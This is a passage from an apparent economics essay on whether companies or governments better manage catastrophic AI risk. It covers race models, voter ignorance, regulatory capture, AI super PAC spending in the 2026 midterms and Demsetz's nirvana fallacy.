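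Gan attributes about 65% of that difference in risk to the contest, and the rest to the fact that each company counts only its share of the danger. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference. These figures depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research. He then sets the contest's strength to produce that behaviour, so the model cannot be used to estimate how strong the real contest is. It does show that, on these assumptions, ignoring rivals' losses would not be enough to make companies race that fast.

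In Gan's main version, adding companies raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Most of these results depend on the winner getting much more than the loser. If the loser in the table got $800 billion instead of $200 billion, companies would stop hurrying at a risk of 6%, not 24%. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Three companies currently share the lead, so being first with a model has not yet shut out rivals. AGI might be different if it could speed up its own improvement, as Tan expects.

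Gan finds that companies would also slow down if they all published their findings immediately, since none could get ahead. In practice they publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies may rush to deploy when there is a benefit to being first, but may also wait too long because the second company can learn from its rival's experiments. Rushing is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar.

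The assumption that AGI is equally risky whoever deploys it also matters. Suppose a company in Tan's example believes that its own system has a 90% chance of being safe but its rival's has only an 80% chance. Deploying first then seems to save it $100 billion in expected losses, more than the $90 billion cost, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. If both companies think they are the safer one, the more worried one may hurry more. But a company that believes its rival is safer has a reason to wait. With the probabilities reversed, the company in the example would not deploy until AGI was worth about $238 billion.

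Safety work does not always slow a company down, either. Trout points out that it is hard to separate from improving the product, so fierce competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident. He does not think competition similarly encourages research on possible catastrophes, which brings little immediate commercial benefit.

Even useful safety work may encourage companies to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

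### Why companies might want common rules

In the table, a company facing a 10% risk will hurry if left to itself, but it would gain $100 billion from a rule that made both companies be careful. Its chief executive could therefore call for regulation while pushing ahead with development, and be sincere about both. Bueno de Mesquita makes this argument in the UChicago Harris article, saying that companies may support common rules because those rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

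In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that credibly commits to going slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too, which may leave all of them better off. Gan finds a weaker effect. If one of three companies slows to the pace of the common limit, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. If the prize is small compared with what the companies already have, a little restraint by one can make the others speed up.

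A voluntary agreement on speed would not last in Gan's model, because each company could gain by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan expects audits to reduce the risk somewhat without slowing the race. Agreements between competitors can also raise antitrust concerns.

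That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Under the race models, these executives could sincerely want a common rule, but their request could also be rent-seeking.

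## Why might voters, politicians and officials neglect the same risk?

A rule that slowed every AI company would have to come from a government, but the people who make up a government would also bear very little of the loss from a catastrophe. Public choice theory predicts that voters won't study the risk, politicians will put off dealing with it, and officials will pay more attention to smaller dangers they could be blamed for.

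### Why voters stay uninformed

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that most citizens have good reason to remain ignorant of politics. Information takes time to gather, and it benefits a voter only if it improves their vote and that vote decides the election.

Suppose one candidate would remove a 0.1% risk of human extinction. At $10 million per life, removing that risk is worth $10,000 to each voter. If a single vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, voting for that candidate is worth a tenth of a cent to the voter. The time it takes to read one article about AI safety is worth more than that.

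A well-informed electorate is a public good because each voter gains if everyone else studies the issues, but can achieve almost nothing by studying them alone. Downs called the resulting ignorance rational, with exceptions such as people who enjoy politics, expect a very close election or want to lobby. An AI company has good reason to lobby, so it will know far more about a proposed AI law than most of the people the law would protect.

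The calculation assumes that voters care only about themselves. A voter who valued all eight billion lives equally would value the same vote at $8 million and should study hard before casting it. Real voters must care about something beyond their own gain, since a vote worth a tenth of a cent to them wouldn't justify even the walk to the polling station. Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013) raises a different objection, that ignorance is rational only for voters who know how little their votes matter. Those who overestimate their influence must be ignorant for some other reason, perhaps one that better information could fix.

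Voters pick up some information without looking for it, from conversation or the radio. They learn more about floods than about AI catastrophes this way, because floods keep happening. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that societies can learn from experience to manage shared resources but cannot learn this way from very rare disasters. The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers and less about rare catastrophes.

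### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They followed each county over time and adjusted for national swings to test whether the president's party did better where it had recently spent more.

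Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, brought the party no detectable gain. Yet each dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $7 or so of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

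The $15 is an average for projects that the government chose to fund, so the next project might save less. The voting result is also limited, because voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and gave no detectable credit for collective relief, such as clearing debris. They may simply prefer money to public goods. That preference would still work against AI safety, which pays individuals nothing directly.

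Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% would do the reverse. They also asked about hypothetical governors who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Increasing prevention spending won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as increasing relief. Voters also approved 82% of 11 actual referendums on disaster preparedness, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects.

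These findings can both be right. Survey respondents knew what each governor had spent, but real voters rarely hear about a flood that a new levee prevented. Gilens and colleagues suspect that prevention gets too little publicity, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Another study, described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), similarly attributes opposition to preparedness to a lack of information about its advantages, not a lack of experience with disasters. If so, politicians could win votes by telling people about prevention. That would probably be harder with AI, because AI disasters are less familiar than floods, which everyone has seen in pictures.

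### A politician's calculation

Suppose the governing party would certainly lose one percentage point of the vote by adopting strict AI safety rules. It would lose 30 points after a catastrophe, but the chance of one before the next election is only 0.2%. Preventing the catastrophe would save the party an average of 0.06 points (0.2% of 30), so adopting the rules would lose it a net 0.94 points. The party would benefit from the rules only if the chance of catastrophe before the election were above 3.3%.

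For society, a 0.2% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $200 billion. If 25 governments in a row each ran that risk over a four-year term, the chance of a catastrophe during that century would be about 5%.

A political party can lose only its votes, much as a judgment-proof company can lose only its assets. The party might lose no more support over a disaster that killed a billion people than over one that killed a million, and after human extinction there would be no election in which voters could punish it.

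Politicians would have reason to act if the numbers were different. A modest rule would be worth passing if it lost the party only 0.05 points. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* suggests that light rules may be easier to pass than its preferred policy, an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. If voters noticed the strict rules and rewarded them with half a point, the party would act at a risk of 1.7% instead of 3.3%. If the chance of catastrophe during the term were 5%, prevention would be worth 1.5 points, more than the party would lose by passing the strict rules even without that reward. Elections therefore give politicians much less reason to neglect a catastrophe they expect within three years than one that seems distant or unlikely.

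Some politicians also care about more than votes. In a lecture on extinction published by the Australian Treasury in May 2026, the minister Andrew Leigh warned that advanced AI could add to the danger. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since giving a lecture loses a politician hardly any votes. Passing an unpopular law would be a better test.

### Bigger budgets

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, theorizes that officials want bigger budgets, although they might be expected to take a longer view because they keep their jobs when governments change. The economist David Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, explains that officials get these budgets because the legislature knows what an agency's work is worth but not what it costs. The agency can therefore exaggerate the cost of doing less and persuade the legislature to buy as much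 work as it can without making a loss.

A hypothetical agency inspects AI models at a cost of $6 million each. The first inspection is worth $10 million to the legislature, and each one after that is worth $100,000 less than the last. The agency should stop after about 40 inspections, when the next would be worth only what it costs. The public would then have a net gain of about $80 million. But the agency can propose about 80 inspections for $480 million, which is about their total worth, so the net gain would disappear. The last of these inspections would cost $6 million and be worth about $2 million.

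According to Miller and Moe, critics of this model most often question its assumption that officials maximise budgets. Officials' salaries may not rise with the budget, and some would prefer an easier job or a policy they believe in. Niskanen later named Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger among the critics who had influenced him most. They argued that managers care about the money left over after necessary costs. An agency run by such managers would do less work than the one in the example and spend more on staff and offices. Brown's *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians* summarises a later version of the theory, in which the legislators on the committees that oversee an agency also want its budget to be larger than the rest of Congress would choose.

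Niskanen's model predicts too much inspection. If a legislature created an agency to prevent AI catastrophes, its officials would have a selfish reason to keep publicizing the danger. The model predicts neglect only where politicians put little value on prevention, or where catastrophic risk is a small part of an agency's work and the agency can grow faster by doing something else.

### Blame for visible mistakes

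Drug approval is the standard example of how blame affects officials. Suppose that approving a new drug now would save 1,000 patients over the next year but kill 100 others through a side effect that another year of testing would reveal. Approving it now would save a net 900 lives. But journalists could find the families of the 100, whereas if the regulator waited, the 1,000 would die of a disease they already had and few people would blame the regulator. An official who fears a visible death more than ten times as much as an invisible one will delay approval.

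Officials sometimes get credit for caution, but usually only when people can see what it prevented. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration who had held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative. In countries that had allowed the drug, thousands of babies had been born with severe defects. If officials prevented a worldwide catastrophe, nobody could make such a comparison, because the catastrophe would not have happened anywhere.

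With AI, the same fear of blame can make officials too careful about ordinary products and not careful enough about catastrophes. An official who approves a medical chatbot will be blamed if it gives a patient fatal advice, while patients who would have benefited from an earlier release may never know. A worldwide catastrophe, by contrast, will probably not happen while that official is in the job. The losses from holding back a frontier model are also much easier to see, because the company, its investors and ministers who want a national lead will complain immediately.

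Whether officials are too cautious about a risk or neglect it depends on how likely a mistake is to come to light during their careers, and on whether the people who lose from caution know that they are losing. The size of the possible harm matters much less. Someone can therefore accept the usual complaints about overregulation and still want rules for frontier AI. In *AI #132 Part 2*, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz dismisses a Cato Institute argument against regulating AI but concedes that such arguments are mostly correct in most contexts.

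A smaller AI disaster could turn neglect into excessive caution. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades* describes how alarm about a risk can spread because people learn from what others seem to believe and want their approval. Activists can deliberately start this process, with good or bad results. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, politicians might rush to prevent another and still do nothing about loss of control.

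### What officials cannot know

Even selfless officials might regulate badly. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, much of it about particular times and places, and that no central planner could collect it. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone gathering it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

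*John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* summarises the economist's related argument that past attempts to predict and regulate the effects of technology have gone badly. Safety tests required by a regulator could easily be out of date within months, and companies might even have to spend money on tests that no longer worked.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules but a weaker one for leaving the decision to companies. The price of an AI model doesn't reflect the danger it poses to everyone else, so the market doesn't collect the knowledge that matters most. That knowledge is also less scattered than in Hayek's example, because a few companies hold much of it, and a government could require them to share it. Officials would need to know a great deal to decide which safeguards are adequate, but much less to stop all training above a certain size.

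### Nobody owns the gains

In the discussion of his essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that private owners may take a longer view than politicians. He gives the example of a retiring farmer, who could earn more in the final year by exhausting the soil but would then have to sell the farm for less. A minister who leaves the country better prepared for a disaster can't sell that improvement on leaving office, and neither can the official who did the work.

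Shareholders can lose money today if they expect an accident in ten years. This is an advantage of companies, because it gives them a reason to look beyond the next quarter, contrary to the common complaint. But the share price reflects only the losses that shareholders would bear, which were 1% of the harm in the earlier example of the early release. Similarly, owning a farm gives the farmer a reason to protect its soil for the future, but not the river that the farm pollutes.

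A commenter, cousin_it, replied that Tabarrok's argument proves too much, because if politicians thought only of themselves until their terms ended, they would sell every decision to the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. Voters can elect people who share their long-term concerns, and many voters have children. This is a fair reply, but it applies only to concerns that voters have, and they may have few concerns about a risk they know little about.

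### Are governments poor stewards of AI risk?

Tabarrok's essay uses many of these incentives to argue against government control of AI. He expects governments to ignore existential risk because most of the harm would come after the next election and fall outside any one country. About 96% of people, for instance, live outside the United States. He thinks governments have much stronger reasons to build AI for their armed forces and to protect organised groups, such as copyright holders, from competition. He points out that governments restricted civilian use of nuclear technology while racing to build nuclear weapons.

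Tabarrok also warns that safety campaigns can backfire. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. An older example is the National Environmental Policy Act, one of the American environmental movement's great successes. Tabarrok says it now obstructs solar and wind farms while exempting some oil and gas projects.

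Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that people who want to regulate AI know that regulation often goes wrong, but think that having none would be even more dangerous. He does not support AI regulation in general, but at a minimum he wants companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they think those systems are safe. At most, he would restrict research on artificial general intelligence to a single United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each major training run.

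The reporting rule avoids several of the problems above because it gives voters free information, gives officials some of the knowledge they lack, and probably loses politicians few votes. The United Nations project avoids fewer. It would remove the race between companies, but the delegates would still have no personal stake in a good decision, and their governments would still face elections or rivals at home.

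Tabarrok also posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, tlevin, objected that it shows only that governments will regulate AI badly by default, not that campaigning for particular rules does more harm than good. The commenter listed successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The CFC ban is an especially good counterexample because the harm was global and long-term. Tabarrok answered that even specific campaigns can encourage other, worse policies. That is true, but as tlevin noted, other people will push for bad policies anyway.

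David Mathers pointed out that the commerce secretary had just chosen Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, for a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the equivalent British institute, said that his colleagues took both misuse and loss of control seriously, though he called this "contingent and precious". These examples disprove the strongest version of Tabarrok's claim, that governments will ignore the risk, but they don't show that officials who take it seriously will prevail when safety requires large sacrifices.

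Tabarrok is persuasive about what governments tend to do if nobody pushes them and how politicians can redirect a campaign, but less so in concluding that governments should have no greater influence over AI. He accepts that companies create large externalities and compete too fast, but asks for a reason to believe that governments can reliably improve matters. Even an unreliable policy could be worth trying if things would be bad enough without it.

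Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, explained this disagreement in the same discussion. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% used to be natural allies of those who put it above 80%. But the rules that the second group wants might themselves cause a disaster, either because they lead to totalitarianism or because governments prove worse than companies at making AI safe.

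To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose a sweeping law has an even chance of halving the risk or adding ten percentage points to it. Suppose also that a narrow reporting rule has an even chance of cutting the risk by a tenth or adding 0.2 percentage points.

| Risk without new rules | Average risk with the sweeping law | Average risk with the reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 9.6% |
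| 80% | 65% | 76.1% |

The sweeping law is a bad gamble for someone who puts the initial risk at 10% and a good one for someone who puts it at 80%. Both would accept the reporting rule, although the second would think it far too weak. Kokotajlo's argument that the alternative is worse therefore supports sweeping laws only if the risk is already high, here above 20%.

Delay also has a downside. Matthew Barnett noted that about 0.7% of people died each year before the pandemic, and suggested that a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk by at least that much to benefit people alive today. This assumes that AI would otherwise save nearly all of those people, so the required reduction is probably smaller. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause at the right moment would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points, which would easily be enough.

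He also thought companies would find it harder to turn a pause to their advantage than more complicated rules. He worried that testing and safeguard requirements could restrict everyone except the largest AI companies. But he did not expect a pause, because he thought those companies were too powerful.

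## Would an AI regulator end up serving the companies?

Kokotajlo's two worries about the largest AI companies concern regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it oversees. This can happen in several ways, most of which don't involve bribery.

### How an industry gains influence

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a few people with a lot at stake organise much more easily than many people with a little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and be worth $60 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain about $20 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But each company has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while a citizen who gave $60 to the campaign for it would almost certainly not affect the result.

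George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out competitors. In return, they offer politicians votes and money. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new major airline start since it was created in 1938. The AI equivalent would be a licence that only today's leading AI companies could obtain.

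Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1967 that the contest for such favours is itself wasteful. In the standard model that grew out of this work, a company's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending, and each of *n* companies competing for a prize worth *V* spends

(*n* − 1)*V* / *n*²

Five companies competing for a licence worth $10 billion would each spend $1.6 billion on lobbyists and lawyers, or $8 billion in total. Any harm the monopoly did afterwards would be an additional loss.

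Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) explains why such favours can look respectable. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere, but expects the resulting rules to fall hardest on small firms. It also thinks large firms have a motive to support such rules, because the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. But a rule that makes a large AI company richer can still be worth having, for example if it requires testing that prevents a catastrophe.

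Officials may also go easy on companies they hope to work for. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, by deHaan and colleagues, found that those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps to show off their skill. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired a former Army Secretary two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. This shows how quickly officials can move to AI companies, but it is a weaker example of capture because an Army Secretary buys technology rather than regulating it.

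Dependence on the industry for information seems the most worrying way for an AI regulator to be captured. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise ask experts, many of whom work for the companies. Even an honest official can adopt the industry's view of which dangers are realistic and which tests are adequate.

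### Barriers and weak rules

Capture can make rules too heavy for small companies or too light for large ones. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on tests and paperwork, that would be half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion. The remedy is to exempt small developers or simplify the requirements. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, does something like this by putting its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

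If the industry has instead persuaded the regulator to accept poor tests or ignore violations, exemptions and simpler rules will make matters worse. The regulator then needs stricter standards, more inspectors and better access to the models. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this second kind "corrosive capture". People who complain about capture without distinguishing the two kinds can easily recommend the wrong remedy.

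For catastrophic risk, weak rules are a more direct danger than barriers to entry. Barriers raise prices and slow innovation, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues they could make a race safer by reducing the number of competitors. They would also concentrate power in fewer companies, which is a separate danger.

Other industries could capture an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the established groups that AI threatens. A regulator that served them might ban useful medical or legal chatbots and do nothing about biological weapons.

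### What do AI policy experts report?

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture in the United States would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the capture of academic research and nine mentioned the management of information.

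These numbers show how many experts thought of each channel, not how much it changed policy. Evidence from other industries is firmer. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules with the final versions. Business comments influenced the rules, while other comments had no comparable effect.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies' own safety evaluations and alignment techniques can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This is hard to prove, because a company that sincerely wanted to make its models safe would develop many of the same tests.

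AI companies' direct lobbying started small. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. But according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and their leaders and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That is still only about 0.01% of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth close to $1 trillion. Under Tullock's model, the companies would spend far more if they expected money to buy favourable laws reliably.

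### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, with $27.9 million from those that favour light regulation and $44.4 million from those that favour stricter rules. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, notes that figures for direct spending leave out groups that don't disclose their donors, so the true amount is probably higher.

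The table follows Gage's account of the main groups.

| Group | Aim | Main funders | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and Florida's 25th District |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for frontier companies | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
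| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Making AI-industry money a liability for candidates | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Under Olson's theory, the companies should have outspent the supporters of regulation, but the supporters spent more, partly because Anthropic was on their side. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, by Gage's count. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the company stipulated that its money not be used on elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigns. The researcher Molly White told WYSU (2026), a public radio station, that the fight mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic could be a bootlegger as well as a Baptist, supporting regulation for commercial advantage as well as on principle. But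 the rules it wants would also bind Anthropic, so they would give it little advantage unless its rivals found them harder to meet.

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Lasher told supporters that he would take no cues from either company (Fortune, 2026).

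AI-industry committees spent $4.8 million over the election cycle supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a South Carolina Senate seat. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in November by 51.1% to 46.7%.

Party explains most of the midterm results, so they are weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Democrats whom Public First supported won, while its Republicans mostly lost, and in Florida the Democrat whom Leading the Future supported beat the Republican whom Public First supported. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

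Local votes are clearer evidence. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. This fits Olson's theory quite well, because a data centre's neighbours have much more at stake than the average voter. It is less encouraging for rules on catastrophic risk, because that risk is not concentrated in any one neighbourhood.

The money may be meant less to win elections than to make politicians afraid of opposing the donors. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the main super PAC network of the cryptocurrency industry, which used a similar strategy, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The high overall win rate helped to make members of Congress afraid of opposing the cryptocurrency industry. One donor to pro-safety candidates said in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) that he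 gave because he feared politicians would otherwise feel unable to speak.

The AI super PACs' ads often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such ads give candidates a reason to be grateful to the industry without telling voters what the industry wants.

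The losses in November probably reduced that fear. Hashim thinks, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), that AI did not decide most people's votes but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to compete in 2028. Officials who write technical standards get far less public attention than candidates, so an industry that fails in elections might still influence the standards.

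### Can a regulator resist capture?

Carpenter and the historian David Moss, in their edited book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), argue that scholars are too quick to diagnose capture. An industry may like a rule that also serves the public, and a regulator may fail because it lacks money or because Congress gave it conflicting goals. They want anyone who claims capture to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it, and that the industry acted deliberately to cause that shift.

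Regulatory capture can be strong, leaving the public worse off than with no regulation, or weak, reducing the benefits of regulation without cancelling them. Weak capture still leaves the public better off than having no regulator, so only strong capture is a reason to abolish one.

Even strong capture can end. In 1978, Congress removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over fares and routes, despite opposition from most large airlines, and it later abolished the board. But this happened 40 years after the board was created, and a similar delay would be far too long for frontier AI.

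Some protections can be built in from the start. A regulator with its own engineers and computing power depends less on companies for information. Wei and colleagues recommend such public expertise, independent funding for AI research, and more access for civil society. Waiting periods before officials can join the industry would limit the revolving door, but they might also discourage good engineers from entering government. Legislatures can also fund an advocate for the unorganised public, as some American states do in insurance regulation.

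Publishing standards and test results also helps, because outsiders can then see when a regulator departs from them. They can't do this with the White House's testing framework, because it is unpublished. Separating the regulator from any agency that profits from AI would remove another conflict of interest, which public ownership of shares in AI companies could create.

None of these protections is certain to work when the companies are this rich and the technology changes this fast. Rules that need little judgement, such as a duty to report serious incidents, may be the safest because they leave companies less to influence.

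### When the regulator repeats the company's mistake

A captured regulator partly reproduces the market failure it was meant to cure. In the earlier example, an early release would earn the company $20 billion and add a 0.1% risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, of which the company could bear only $1 trillion. Let *w* be the weight that a regulator gives to everyone else's losses, from 0 for complete capture to 1 for none. The regulator then counts an expected loss of

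0.1% × ($1 trillion + *w* × $99 trillion)

If *w* is 0, this comes to $1 billion, and the regulator approves the release, as the company would. It blocks the release once *w* is above about 19%, so a regulator that cares about the public only a fifth as much as it should could still stop this release. If the risk were 0.03%, the release would still be a mistake for society, but *w* would have to be above about 66% for the regulator to block it. Partial capture is therefore most harmful when the case against a release is strong but not overwhelming.

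The regulator could be worse than no regulator if its approval protected the company from lawsuits or its rules replaced stricter state laws. Leading the Future wants a single national law that overrides state laws. If the industry weakened that law, no state could make up for it.

Relying on company information also makes the regulator fail where the company fails. Suppose a company's tests miss 10% of dangerous models, and a regulator's own tests would miss 20% of them. If the mistakes are independent, only 2% of dangerous models get past both. But if the regulator just reads the company's results, it misses every model the company missed, so 10% get past both.

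## How can two imperfect custodians be compared fairly?

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, argued for comparing real institutions with one another. He criticized the "nirvana approach", which compares a real institution with an ideal one and treats any gap as a reason to replace it. Economists now usually call this the nirvana fallacy. Someone who wants a government to take over AI risk because companies take too little care also has to show that the government would take more. Likewise, if the argument against regulation is that regulators often serve the industry, it has to include evidence that companies would do better without them.

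Demsetz was replying to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private companies would invest too little in invention, so the government or some other non-profit body should pay for it. Arrow explained why companies would fall short but said little about whether a government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, likens this to a skating judge who watches one skater and then gives the prize to the other.

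An ideal can still be a useful yardstick. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), Demsetz accepts that one can measure how far each practical option falls short of the same ideal and choose the closest. An ideal custodian would have refused the early release in the earlier example, which earned $20 billion at a 0.1% risk of a $100 trillion loss. That standard is fair if it applies to both companies and governments.

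### Three fallacies in both directions

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three more specific mistakes, and people on either side of the AI debate can make each of them.

He called one the "grass is always greener" fallacy. People commit it when they argue that a state laboratory would be safer because companies cut corners on safety, without asking what the state laboratory would do. They also commit it when they argue that companies should regulate themselves because the industry would capture a regulator. In the earlier example, a regulator that gave the public's losses only a quarter of their proper weight would still have blocked the early release, while the company would have gone ahead.

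The "free lunch" fallacy is ignoring what must be given up to get an improvement. Arrow complained that people could not buy contracts to protect themselves against every risk. Demsetz replied that such contracts might cost more to sell than they were worth, and that if so, their absence was not inefficient. Supporters of a law requiring companies to prove a model harmless before release would make this mistake if they ignored the medical treatments the law might delay. So would supporters of leaving catastrophes to insurers, if they ignored the cost of inspections and of setting aside enough capital.

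The "people could be different" fallacy blames an institution for ordinary human behaviour. People with insurance tend to be less careful, so insurers leave some risks uncovered, and Arrow counted this as a failure of the market. Demsetz saw the carelessness as a cost like any other, and pointed out that nobody calls a mine inefficient for leaving the ore that costs most to extract in the ground. A state laboratory that is safe only if no president ever misuses it depends on people behaving differently from how they do, and so does self-regulation that works only if chief executives give up billions of dollars to protect strangers.

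Taken too far, Demsetz's argument makes every existing arrangement look efficient, because some cost always explains why nobody has improved it. Organising eight billion people to bargain with AI companies would be far too expensive, so they don't bargain. On Demsetz's view, the lack of a bargain is inefficient only if another institution could protect them at a lower cost. A legislature might well do so, since it can bind a company without negotiating with everyone on Earth, but that depends on how a real legislature would behave.

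### Comparing the same task

Ronald Coase had made a similar point in 1960, when he urged economists to compare the total effects of different arrangements, including doing nothing. In *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994), the law professor Neil Komesar turned this into a practical rule of asking how markets, courts and politics would each handle the same task. It would be unfair, for example, to compare how well companies write software with how badly governments buy it. The relevant task here is deciding whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe, and a body that is good at building models can still be bad at making that decision.

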